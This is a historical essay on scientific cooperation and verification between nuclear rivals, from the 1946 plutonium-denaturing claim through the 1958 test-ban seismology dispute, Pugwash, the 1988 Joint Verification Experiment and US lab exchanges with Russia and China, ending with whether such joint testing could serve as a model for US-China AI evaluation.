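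Denaturing works for uranium because nobody can make a practical bomb from uranium-235 heavily diluted with uranium-238. Inspectors still rely on this to distinguish ordinary reactor fuel from bomb material. Denaturing was always doubtful for plutonium. *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2019) traces the idea of denaturing plutonium to a wartime setback. One isotope, plutonium-240, releases neutrons spontaneously. In the simplest type of bomb, which fires two pieces of metal together, these neutrons would start the chain reaction too early and blow the pieces apart with little effect. The Manhattan Project therefore had to develop implosion, a much faster method that squeezes the metal from all sides.

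The success of implosion had already shown that the difficulty caused by plutonium-240 depended on the weapon's design, but some scientists still concluded that enough of it would spoil any weapon. However, plutonium-240 can also split in the conditions inside a bomb, so it does not dilute the explosive as uranium-238 does. It can start the chain reaction early, which makes the explosion smaller and less predictable but does not reliably prevent it.

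The consultants wrote that denatured material was unusable "by any methods we now know", that new methods might change this, and that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". Much of this caution was missing from public discussion. Time magazine called the sentence on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report. Twelve days after publication, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, issued a correction through the State Department (1946), in a press release printed with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They explained that in some cases denaturing would only weaken a bomb. They added that a country would need one to three years to build plants to remove the denaturant and process enough material, but that if it might already have such plants, nobody should count on even one year's warning.

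The twelve could not publish the technical facts for security reasons, so Soviet scientists had to take the key claim on trust. This was a serious weakness in a plan meant for the whole world. The Soviet government rejected the version that the United States presented to the UN, but mainly because it would have had to accept outside control while the Americans still had their bombs. The line drawn in 1946 therefore never became policy.

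In 1962 the United States tested a bomb containing what it called reactor-grade plutonium, which is high in plutonium-240. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* gives a yield of less than 20 kilotons (the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT). The government kept the test secret for 15 years (Jones, 2013, *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...*) and released further details only in 1994.

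The physicist Alexander DeVolpi suspects that the plutonium was purer than the label "reactor-grade" suggests, and that officials may have overstated the yield. The label is misleading because its definition has changed. In 1962 American officials applied it to plutonium containing more than 7% plutonium-240, but since the 1970s they have reserved it for 19% or more, so material called reactor-grade in 1962 might not meet the later definition. DeVolpi's doubts weaken the test as proof, but the physical argument against denaturing plutonium does not depend on the test.

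### The Geneva conference of 1955

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower replaced the idea of an international monopoly with an offer of nuclear knowledge and material to countries that promised to use them peacefully. In August 1955 the United Nations brought more than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries to Geneva for a conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, with the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha as president.

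Before the conference, each nuclear power decided which of its secrets to release. Scientists could present reactor designs, basic nuclear measurements and the chemistry of used fuel, but governments kept enrichment and weapon design secret. The Americans described Purex, a process that uses a solvent to separate plutonium and leftover uranium from the radioactive waste in used fuel. The consultants of 1946 had listed this kind of separation, called reprocessing, as a dangerous activity. Publishing it served a civil purpose because engineers expected uranium to run short and planned to fuel future reactors with plutonium. Officials also seem to have assumed that plutonium from power reactors was, or could be made, unsuitable for bombs.

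The openness had scientific benefits. American, British and Soviet physicists had separately and secretly measured how readily uranium and plutonium absorb neutrons. When they compared their figures, they found that these largely agreed. In effect, they had reached a joint finding through parallel testing. The agreement also indicated that keeping such basic figures secret had protected very little.

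India is the clearest example of how the release could help a weapons programme. Its reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, opened in 1964 and used the Purex process to extract the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974. India also needed a reactor, which Canada supplied, and heavy water, which came from the United States. Many of its scientists had trained abroad. The published chemistry probably saved them time, but it would have been of little use without the reactor.

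Other countries owed less to the conference. France had developed its own extraction chemistry before 1955, and Israel got its reprocessing plant through a secret arrangement with the French. Pakistan's first bombs used uranium enriched with secret centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from a plant in the Netherlands. The conference probably helped weapons programmes only modestly compared with the direct supply of equipment. Its main fault was to treat reprocessing as civil because it had a civil use, even though a country that can reprocess used fuel has solved one of the hardest problems in making a bomb.

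### The Conference of Experts, 1958

By the mid-1950s fallout from nuclear tests had made a test ban popular, but the United States would not sign one without a way to detect cheating. Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before the diplomats negotiated. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political question, then gave in. Experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva in July and August 1958. The physicist James Fisk led the Americans, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which also included a senior diplomat.

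These scientists had to use seismology, a civil science, to tell bombs from earthquakes. They quickly agreed that they could detect tests in the air and the ocean. Underground tests were much harder, because thousands of earthquakes a year produce similar signals. The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was by the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it first moves downwards at some of them. When the signal is weak, background noise can easily hide this first movement.

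*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the experts arrived at the size of the network. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90% of events down to 1 kiloton. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He thought his system could identify 90% of the earthquakes that looked like explosions of 5 kilotons or more. Estimates of how many suspicious events would remain each year ranged from 20 to 100.

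The conference adopted a system based on Penney's proposal and declared it "technically feasible" to set up "a workable and effective control system". The experts did not settle who could order an on-site inspection, and they had seismic measurements from only one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier (Barth 1998, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*).

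#### How new data reopened the finding

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in a series called Hardtack II. On 30 December senior officials and scientists met in Washington to discuss the results. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that the signals were only about 60% as strong as they had expected from Rainier, and that the first movement was harder to see. American seismologists concluded that the experts' statements about 5 kilotons "apply more nearly to about 20 KT". Fisk warned that further tests could move the estimate in either direction. Even so, the group agreed it had to reopen the question.

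James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, told the meeting that Soviet officials would be suspicious at first but would probably accept the data if he approached them properly. He briefed his Soviet counterpart privately on 5 January 1959, before the Americans published anything. But Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data, and their scientists did not discuss the data with the Americans until November.

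At the meetings that followed, the two sides disagreed about nearly everything. The Soviet scientists rejected the American seismograph because it did not match the 1958 specifications. Fisk replied that no existing instrument did. The Soviet scientists also wanted to leave out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where the structure of the Earth weakens the signals, but the Americans insisted on using every reading. For the Blanca test, the American method gave a magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviet method 5.1.

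Each side then fitted a formula to the relation between an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, and its seismic magnitude, M. The American formula was M = 3.65 + log Y, and the Soviet one was M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. Richards and Zavales give formulas that seismologists worked out decades later from many more tests: 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for Nevada and 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for the main Soviet test site. The table shows what each formula implies:

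| Formula | 1 kiloton | 5 kilotons | 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 1959 | 3.65 | 4.35 | 4.95 |
| Soviet, 1959 | 4.20 | 4.67 | 5.07 |
| Nevada, published 1981 | 3.92 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| Main Soviet site, published 1992 | 4.45 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

The 1959 formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons and differ most at 1 kiloton, where there was least evidence. The gap mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The Americans thought that about 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet figure was 3,000. Comparison with later formulas is rough, because scientists at the time used several magnitude scales that did not quite match, but it suggests that the correct formula for Nevada lay between the American and Soviet ones. Explosions at the main Soviet site, which the Americans most wanted to monitor, turned out to be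 easier to detect than either side had calculated.

In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists had established that the number was about zero. The 1958 finding was based on almost no evidence, but it was closer to the truth than the better-informed correction of 1959.

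The Americans raised a stronger objection, based on a theory called decoupling. The theory predicted that if a country exploded a bomb inside a very large underground cavity, the rock would absorb less of the shock and the seismic signal would shrink by a factor of up to 300. Later experiments with chemical explosives supported the idea but found a smaller reduction. The Soviet delegation was outraged that the Americans had worked on ways to cheat. However, Hans Bethe, one of the two physicists who presented the theory, was a prominent supporter of a test ban. His willingness to present a theory that weakened the case for a ban is good evidence of his honesty.

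Barth found no sign in the records that either government had told its scientists to distort the data. Yet every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether they wanted a ban. He concludes that the science was uncertain enough to allow both readings. The working group ended without a joint statement, and its report set out the American, British and Soviet views in separate annexes.

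The experts had also found in 1958 that tests in the air and the ocean were easy to detect, and nobody had reopened that part of their work. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, partly because of the dispute over seismology, though the US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had opposed a full ban anyway. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

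### Pugwash and missile defence, 1957-72

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They met in response to a manifesto by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, which had asked scientists to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The meeting became a regular series of conferences, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat helped to run. Participants spoke for themselves, but the Soviet ones were well connected. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash)* (1994), Rotblat recalls that Alexander Topchiev, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the first Soviet delegation.

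The group's best-known claim to influence concerns anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists argued that an attacker could defeat these defences with decoys or extra missiles, so building them would only lead the other side to build more weapons. Most people, including the Soviet leaders, thought the defences were harmless. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* describes talks in 1964 in which the Americans made their case to Soviet colleagues and proposed a treaty. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government.

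The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. It restricted what they could deploy but allowed most kinds of research. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The technical argument behind it still holds, since no country has a defence that could stop a large attack by a major nuclear power.

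*Communicators in the Cold War*, a study of Pugwash and a smaller US-Soviet study group, credits the two with a "major contribution" to the change in Moscow's position. Soviet archives offer some support for this. In September 1972 Millionshchikov's office drafted a report to the Academy that attributed six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty and the treaties on biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. The draft shows that a leading participant wanted the credit, but not that he deserved it. There is reason to doubt the claim, because six treaties in 15 years would be an unusually good record for a series of conferences.

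The memoirs need similar care. In the 1994 interview, Rotblat discusses Millionshchikov's part in Soviet willingness to join the treaty, but gives the year of Millionshchikov's death as 1982 instead of 1973. The rest of the story may still be accurate, but Rotblat was describing events from more than 20 years earlier, in a movement to which he had given much of his life.

The timing raises another difficulty. In June 1967, three years after the talks that Physics Today describes, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences. The Soviet leaders changed their minds over the following years, but by then they had other reasons, as their own system around Moscow was performing poorly and the United States was preparing to build a more advanced one. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who was not part of Pugwash, also urged the leadership in July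 1967 to accept limits. Soviet weapons scientists could work out for themselves that missile defence was easy to defeat.

Historians are cautious about Pugwash's influence on policy. Kraft (2018) writes that Pugwash "arguably" influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and "may" have influenced policy directly. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, notes that Pugwash's private meetings and complex organisation make it hard to research. *Pugwash in the 21st Century* refers to the movement's "modest impact on world politics".

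The historian Benjamin Wilson's book *Strange Stability*, reviewed by Matias (2026), also questions the independence of some American scientists. Wilson describes how Bethe and Richard Garwin, two physicists famous for a 1968 magazine article against missile defence, first submitted a draft in favour of the system and changed it under pressure from the editors. According to the review, both had contracts with weapons makers at the time. This affects how far readers should trust the two men as neutral witnesses, but it matters less for their technical argument, which other physicists could check.

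The most likely explanation is that Pugwash made Soviet scientists familiar with the American argument years before their government needed it. When missile defence began to look expensive and ineffective, Artsimovich and Millionshchikov could explain why a treaty would serve Soviet interests and assure officials that the American proposal was not a trick. This fits Adler's theory of how experts on each side persuade their own government. A record of the Soviet leadership's discussions in which someone cites the scientists' advice would be better evidence.

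### Why some findings lasted longer than others

The findings that lasted rested on something each side could check for itself, such as the need for uranium or the fallout from an atmospheric test. Soviet physicists could work out the weakness of missile defence with their own calculations, but they could not check the claim about denaturing because the Americans withheld the facts. Eminent scientists also backed claims that did not last. Oppenheimer signed the statement on denaturing, and in 1939 Fermi and Bohr both doubted that anyone could build a bomb.

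Experts were also too relaxed about fission in 1939 and about plutonium in 1946, and too pessimistic about seismology in 1959. So a group that wants to be safe cannot just adopt the more alarming estimate, particularly if a false alarm would prevent a useful agreement. It can state how uncertain its finding is and plan to review it. The consultants of 1946 insisted on constant re-examination but had no Soviet partners to do it with. The experts of 1958 worked with Soviet counterparts, but they had not agreed on how to handle new data, so when the Americans produced some, they seemed to be breaking a deal.

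A procedure agreed in the summer of 1958 could have specified which instruments counted, how to treat weak readings at middle distances, and which magnitude scale to use. Nobody yet knew which choices would favour which side. The experts might still have disagreed about decoupling, and they could not have settled how many unexplained events a government should tolerate. Richards and Zavales regard that last question as political and think officials were wrong to hand it to scientists. Khrushchev had made much the same complaint before the conference began.

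The 1963 treaty suggests another precaution: dividing a finding into parts that can stand alone. The experts had assessed monitoring in the air, in the oceans and underground separately, so governments could use the undisputed parts while the argument about earthquakes continued. If the experts had given a single verdict on whether monitoring would work, the Hardtack data would have put the whole verdict back in dispute.

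## Joint experiments and laboratory exchanges between nuclear rivals since 1986

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They took 16 years to ratify it, largely because they could not agree on how to measure each other's explosions. Cochran (1990) told a US Senate committee in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that American estimates of large Soviet tests in 1974 had an uncertainty factor of two. If seismologists measured 150 kilotons, the 95% confidence range for the actual yield was 75 to 300 kilotons.

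In 1986 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), and his Soviet partners began arranging for scientists from both countries to take measurements together. In the 1950s American and Soviet experts had mostly argued over data that one side had collected alone.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended his country's nuclear tests in July 1985 and said that verification would not be an obstacle to a complete ban. At a workshop in Moscow the following May, Cochran proposed that American and Soviet scientists set up seismic stations near each country's main test site and staff them jointly. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev, got his government's approval within a week. The NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement on 28 May 1986.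 In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) recalls that the NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks, and that the team got an American export licence for its equipment in just over a week.

The first station opened on 9 July. By the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The teams started with borrowed seismometers on the surface and later added high-frequency instruments in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there is less noise. American seismologists worked at the stations in rotating pairs with Soviet colleagues.

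The Americans could record earthquakes, industrial explosions and American nuclear tests, but not Soviet tests. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every test, had the instruments shut down and sealed them. The stations could restart the day after the test, but the American team took so long to get back to them that the stations were off about half the time that spring. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the project's purpose was to show that scientists could detect secret tests. A sceptic could reply that the project did not show that the stations could measure a Soviet test, because they were shut down for every one.

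The stations did help to measure Soviet tests indirectly. Seismic waves lose less strength in the rock under Semipalatinsk than under Nevada, so the same explosion looks bigger from a distance in Kazakhstan. Under the formulas that Richards and Zavales give for the two sites, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.1, and an analyst who applied the Nevada formula to it would estimate about 470 kilotons. American analysts corrected for the difference, but by too little, and the Reagan administration used their estimates to accuse Moscow of likely violations.

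The recordings of American tests could improve the correction because a signal weakens by the same amount in either direction between two places, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. The early results were consistent with Soviet compliance. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded from many studies that the Soviet Union was respecting a limit consistent with the treaty.

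The teams also tested how small an explosion they could detect. In September 1987 they set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons near the Soviet test site, and Physics Today (1989) printed a recording of a 10-ton explosion made 650 kilometres away. Ten tons is a hundredth of a kiloton, while the experts of 1958 had argued about explosions of 5 kilotons. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the instruments had improved, because the seismologists knew when and where to look and nobody was trying to hide the explosion.

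Access was poorer on the American side. Visa conditions kept visiting Soviet seismologists out of Nevada in 1986, so they chose the station sites from California, using slides, maps and rock samples. The three Nevada stations opened in April 1988. That month the US government began to take over funding for the joint network inside the Soviet Union, which is good evidence that the data were useful. The NRDC had reason to praise its own project because it was campaigning for a test ban, but the US Defense Department's research agency, whose budget later paid for the network, did not share that goal.

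### The governments' joint experiment of 1988

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two governments then let each other's scientists measure a nuclear test from close by. They agreed in December 1987 on test explosions of between 100 and 150 kilotons, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

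The Americans wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests with CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. This gives the speed of the shock, from which scientists calculate the yield. The Soviet government preferred seismology, which works from a distance. Soviet experts also objected that CORRTEX was unreliable if the host country cheated, because the visitors needed accurate information about the local rock and the position of the equipment.

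Both sides used both approaches in the experiment. The Americans prepared 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk, according to photograph captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. File lists in the US National Archives show that at the Nevada test the Soviet team handed over a document on the rock's properties in the measurement zone and the Americans supplied timing results and five diskettes of data. Each government also told the other the yields of five past tests.

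Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bomb, was in the Nevada control room. In *Adventures in scientific nuclear diplomacy*, Hecker (2011) remembers sitting across the table from Viktor Mikhailov, the scientific leader of the Soviet delegation. Hecker hoped the bomb's yield would stay below 150 kilotons, Mikhailov hoped his own cable would work, and both happened.

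The two countries ratified the treaty in 1990. Its final rules allowed both methods and gave them equal weight. By then, either method was accurate to about 30% or better, so a measurement of 150 kilotons indicated a true yield of roughly 115 to 195 kilotons, compared with 75 to 300 in 1974. Cochran told the Senate that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union had since reduced the uncertainty to about 15%, and that running the whole network for a year cost a fraction of one CORRTEX measurement.

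Cochran's main criticism was that national security did not require such accuracy. He thought the Reagan administration had insisted on CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban. He quoted Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that time spent on such experiments made it easier to "stave off" demands for a ban. Van der Vink and Paine likewise argue that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismology. In its statement on the day of the Nevada test, published by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House named winning Soviet acceptance of CORRTEX as an aim. The experiment settled a real dispute about measurement, but governments can also choose a joint technical question because it keeps scientists away from a more awkward one.

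In 1990 the US administration was still keeping the experiment's results and the ten exchanged yields secret from the public, although Cochran reported that the Soviet side did not object to releasing them. Independent seismologists therefore could not check the finding.

### A warhead in the Black Sea

Cochran and Velikhov next tried to find out whether radiation detectors could locate a nuclear warhead on a ship. Moscow wanted limits on nuclear-armed cruise missiles at sea, and Washington argued that nobody could verify them. The US Navy also refused to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, partly because many foreign ports objected to them.

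Cochran (1989) wrote that the US government opposed the experiment. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) repeats an account that Yuli Khariton, who led one of the Soviet weapons laboratories, also objected strenuously and that Gorbachev overruled him.

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet cruiser *Slava* anchored off Yalta with one missile in its launch tubes. Three members of the US Congress and several reporters came to watch. The scientists carried out seven experiments:

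| Detectors | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium detector for gamma rays | On the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet neutron detectors | In helicopters flying past | Detected the warhead from up to 76 metres |
| Three portable Soviet gamma-ray detectors | On the ship | Less precise than the American detector, and added nothing to its result |
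| Large Soviet gamma-ray detector on a truck | On a vessel alongside | Detected the radioactivity of the ship's steel but not the warhead |
| Soviet gamma-ray telescope | On shore | Did not detect the warhead |

The results settled a disagreement among Soviet scientists. One academician had claimed that detectors could find warheads from kilometres away, while a joint American-Soviet study group had calculated a range of tens of metres. At meetings that July and December, scientists from both countries agreed that the better detectors could find this warhead as the navy normally carried it. They also agreed that these methods would probably fail if a navy shielded its warheads or stored them near a reactor.

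*The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) reports that the American instrument detected not only the warhead but also traces of uranium-232, which implied that Soviet factories recycled uranium from military reactors into weapons. Fetter and von Hippel were also surprised that all the uranium was highly enriched. The Soviet hosts had limited the measurement to ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over the physicists to enforce the limit. Cochran admits that he and Steve Fetter got about 24 minutes by adding "setup and calibration periods", which complicates the view that such experiments build trust.

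*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) claimed that inspections like this one reveal no detailed information about a warhead's design. The Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Scientists at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, had compared the measurements with a library of American designs to see which fitted best. Cochran heard that they had worked out the warhead's general type, and considered this harmless. The physicists were probably right that an outsider could not reconstruct a bomb from their data, but an expert with many designs to compare them with could learn more than they had allowed for. Similarly, a company with many AI models of its own may be able to learn more from a rival's test scores than the public can.

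The experiment's effect on policy is uncertain. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, America's most senior military officer, rejected taking tactical nuclear weapons off ships, partly because he saw no effective way to verify it. Less than two years later President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would remove these weapons, without a treaty or any joint inspection. Cochran thinks the audience mattered more than the physics, because politicians who ignore a report will pay attention to a demonstration.

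### The Russian laboratories

As the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, the Bush administration worried about Soviet nuclear scientists and stocks of bomb material. Scientists from the two countries' laboratories had met during the 1988 experiment, and Hecker took this opportunity to propose that the laboratory directors exchange visits. The Russian directors visited Livermore and Los Alamos in February 1992. Later that month Hecker flew to Sarov, the closed city where Soviet scientists had built their first bomb. Khariton, by then 88, met him on the tarmac and said he had been waiting 40 years for this.

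The most urgent problem was securing more than 1,000 tons of plutonium and enriched uranium spread over hundreds of sites and buildings. Guards often went unpaid, and their guns were not always loaded. The Russian atomic energy ministry turned down US government help with these stocks, claiming they were under control. The laboratories got around this refusal when Hecker signed agreements with the first three institutes in June 1994. By 2011, hundreds of Americans had helped Russian colleagues guard and account for the material. Russian scientists in turn visited American sites, including the plutonium facility at Los Alamos.

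They also did basic science together. Metallurgists add gallium to plutonium to keep it in a form they can shape. American and Russian researchers had disagreed for 40 years about whether that form is permanently stable. Hecker and Lidia Timofeeva, who led the Russian work, concluded in 2000 that it is not, as the Russians had held, but that it changes slowly enough to stay usable. A director of Los Alamos had little reason to invent a result that favored the Russians, so this is one of the more convincing parts of Hecker's account.

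Hecker's account begins largely with governments and weapons laboratories. In *Discussions in scientific nuclear diplomacy*, DeVolpi (2012) objects that private groups did much of the early work, and names Cochran and Frank von Hippel of the Federation of American Scientists. He adds that the American weapons laboratories had "formidably and systematically opposed" such contact during the Cold War, and that scientists who took part risked their funding and security clearances. DeVolpi had visited the two main Russian weapons laboratories before Hecker did.

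In his published reply, Hecker (2012) accepted that the private groups had prepared the way and praised DeVolpi's early visits, but defended the laboratories' conduct. The laboratories had the expertise and the access, but people outside them first showed that contact was possible, which matters for anyone who wants to copy the exchanges.

The exchange with Russia shrank in the 2000s. Hecker attributes this to growing bureaucracy, tighter restrictions by the Russian security services and the end of the Russian laboratories' financial crisis. Some of their scientists had gone three to six months without pay in the 1990s, and American money had been part of the exchange's appeal.

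### The Chinese laboratories and the Cox Committee

Hecker visited Chinese nuclear laboratories in early 1994. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) reports that the State Department asked the Energy Department that July to set up scientific contacts. In October, Hecker took a team to China's main weapons laboratory, in Mianyang. The Chinese scientists offered to work together on subjects from nuclear energy to environmental modelling.

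The Americans started with a narrow topic, the protection and accounting of nuclear material. Hecker explains that China's weapons programme was less sophisticated than Russia's, so Chinese scientists could learn much more from the Americans. The work led to a joint demonstration at a civilian nuclear site in Beijing in 1998.

The Americans also gained information from the exchanges. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that American visitors saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including the test site at Lop Nur. What they learned about the site's tunnels and geology later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely.

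The programme ended in 1999, after a select committee of the US House of Representatives, led by the Republican Christopher Cox, accused China of large-scale nuclear espionage. The committee wrote that Chinese penetration of the American weapons laboratories spanned "at least the past several decades and almost certainly continues today". It judged that China had been collecting intelligence on small American warheads since the 1970s, mainly from the national laboratories, and pointed to visits by Chinese weapons scientists and managers to Los Alamos and Livermore.

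Scientists disputed both the espionage claims and how the exchange was portrayed. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a rebuttal in the Energy Department's research archive, rejects the suggestion that the meetings were uncontrolled and argues that elaborate controls protected secret information from the beginning. A Stanford group also challenged the committee's accuracy. In an article for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), Hecker still rejects the common American view that China built its arsenal mainly by theft and imitation.

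The people who ran the exchange had an obvious interest in defending it. But by the committee's own dates, the spying began in the 1970s, so the exchange, which started in 1994, cannot explain it. The dates do not show that the visits were harmless or that no espionage took place. An American intelligence assessment of April 1999 found that China had obtained secret weapons information, but could not determine how much this had contributed to China's progress compared with published work and China's own research.

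The best-known espionage case, the FBI's investigation of the Los Alamos physicist Wen Ho Lee, collapsed in 2000. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information and left jail. The exchange had ended by then, and Hecker writes that meaningful contact did not resume until 2004, without the Chinese weapons institutes. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was still asking for the laboratory programme to resume with its less sensitive parts.

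Work on terminology was easier to continue because it required no visits to weapons sites and revealed nothing about either arsenal. In 2008 the arms-control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms-control scientists published a glossary of nuclear security terms in English and Chinese. They produced a single book, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams later wrote separate glossaries for AI. Nuclear specialists had an advantage because the meaning of an AI term like "loss of control" varies between languages, unlike that of "enriched uranium".

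### Does the argument carry over to AI?

The case for using these exchanges as a model for AI depends on four premises:

1. Both sides face a danger that neither can deal with alone.
2. Both have experts who can check each other's work.
3. There is a definite object to measure.
4. Governments can license the contact.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 English-language works that explicitly use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, for example by showing which policies would fail. Selecting works this way probably under-represents writers who think the comparison worthless, although she reports their objections.

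According to several works Hatz reviews, governments have no shared sense of danger about AI and agree about it much less than they did about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. But the laboratory exchanges didn't depend on broad agreement about nuclear weapons. American and Russian scientists worked together to protect plutonium from theft while both countries kept their missiles. A joint test of whether AI helps terrorists or criminals could rest on a similarly narrow concern. However, a shared danger does not guarantee that contact will last. The programme with China also dealt with theft, and it ended within five years.

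Expertise was most equal in 1988, when the Americans and Soviets both had decades of experience with nuclear tests. Neither had much to teach the other about building bombs, so a visit was less risky. The American and Chinese programmes were less equal, which made the Americans more cautious. American and Chinese AI researchers are probably closer in skill than the nuclear scientists of 1994 were, because they publish in the same journals and can study the same open-weight models. The gap between their best unreleased models is harder for outsiders to judge. If it is large, the side that is ahead will have the same worry as Hecker.

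The analogy is weakest on measurement. An explosion has one yield, and a better seismometer brings the estimate closer to it. A model's score can keep rising as testers give it more computing power or better tools, so two honest teams may never arrive at a single true value. Nuclear material also gives off radiation, while software can be copied without leaving a trace outside the computer. Hatz reports that some researchers would therefore rather monitor AI chips, which are physical objects. Counting chips would help with a treaty on computing power, but it would not show whether a model can break into a hospital's network.

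AI researchers have one advantage over the nuclear scientists, because both sides can test the same open-weight model as often as they like, whereas the Soviet Union provided one warhead for one day.

Hatz also reports Jeffrey Ding's research on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology. Ding found that transferring more complex technologies depends more on close technical cooperation and trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. This suggests starting with simple test protocols, which a laboratory can follow from a written description, and leaving anything that requires access to a company's own model until later.

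The strongest objection is to the premise about governments. The weapons laboratories were state bodies or worked under contract to the state. Gorbachev could order his military to provide a warhead, and Washington could approve or end an exchange by itself. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. An American or Chinese official can license a meeting between AI companies, but that does not give the companies a reason to attend. Unlike Livermore and Los Alamos, which were also rivals, AI companies compete for customers, so a company may fear the other firms in the room as much as the foreign government.

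The American government paid Russian institutes that badly needed the money, and cooperation declined once they needed it less. The leading AI companies are rich, so no government could buy their time as cheaply. They might still take part if a joint test helped them sell products abroad or avoid stricter regulation, but the nuclear cases provide no evidence of this because the weapons laboratories had no such motives.

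The NRDC project is a closer precedent than the laboratory exchanges for researchers outside AI companies. A private group with borrowed instruments worked with a state academy, and it needed its own government only for an export licence and its partners' visas. University researchers could similarly run a joint test on an open-weight model without waiting for a company to grant access. Their results would cover only models that anyone can download, much as the seismologists in Kazakhstan could not record the Soviet tests.

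## Keeping the research civil

A joint test between universities is much easier to arrange if both governments accept the work as civil. Research is fully civil when it has no military purpose, no military or intelligence body pays for it, the researchers may publish what they find, and they may choose their colleagues. Many projects meet only some of these conditions.

A civil purpose is easy to claim but hard to preserve, because buyers decide how to use a product. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, opposes any use of them as weapons, but its drones have been used on a massive scale in the war in Ukraine, as Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) point out in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

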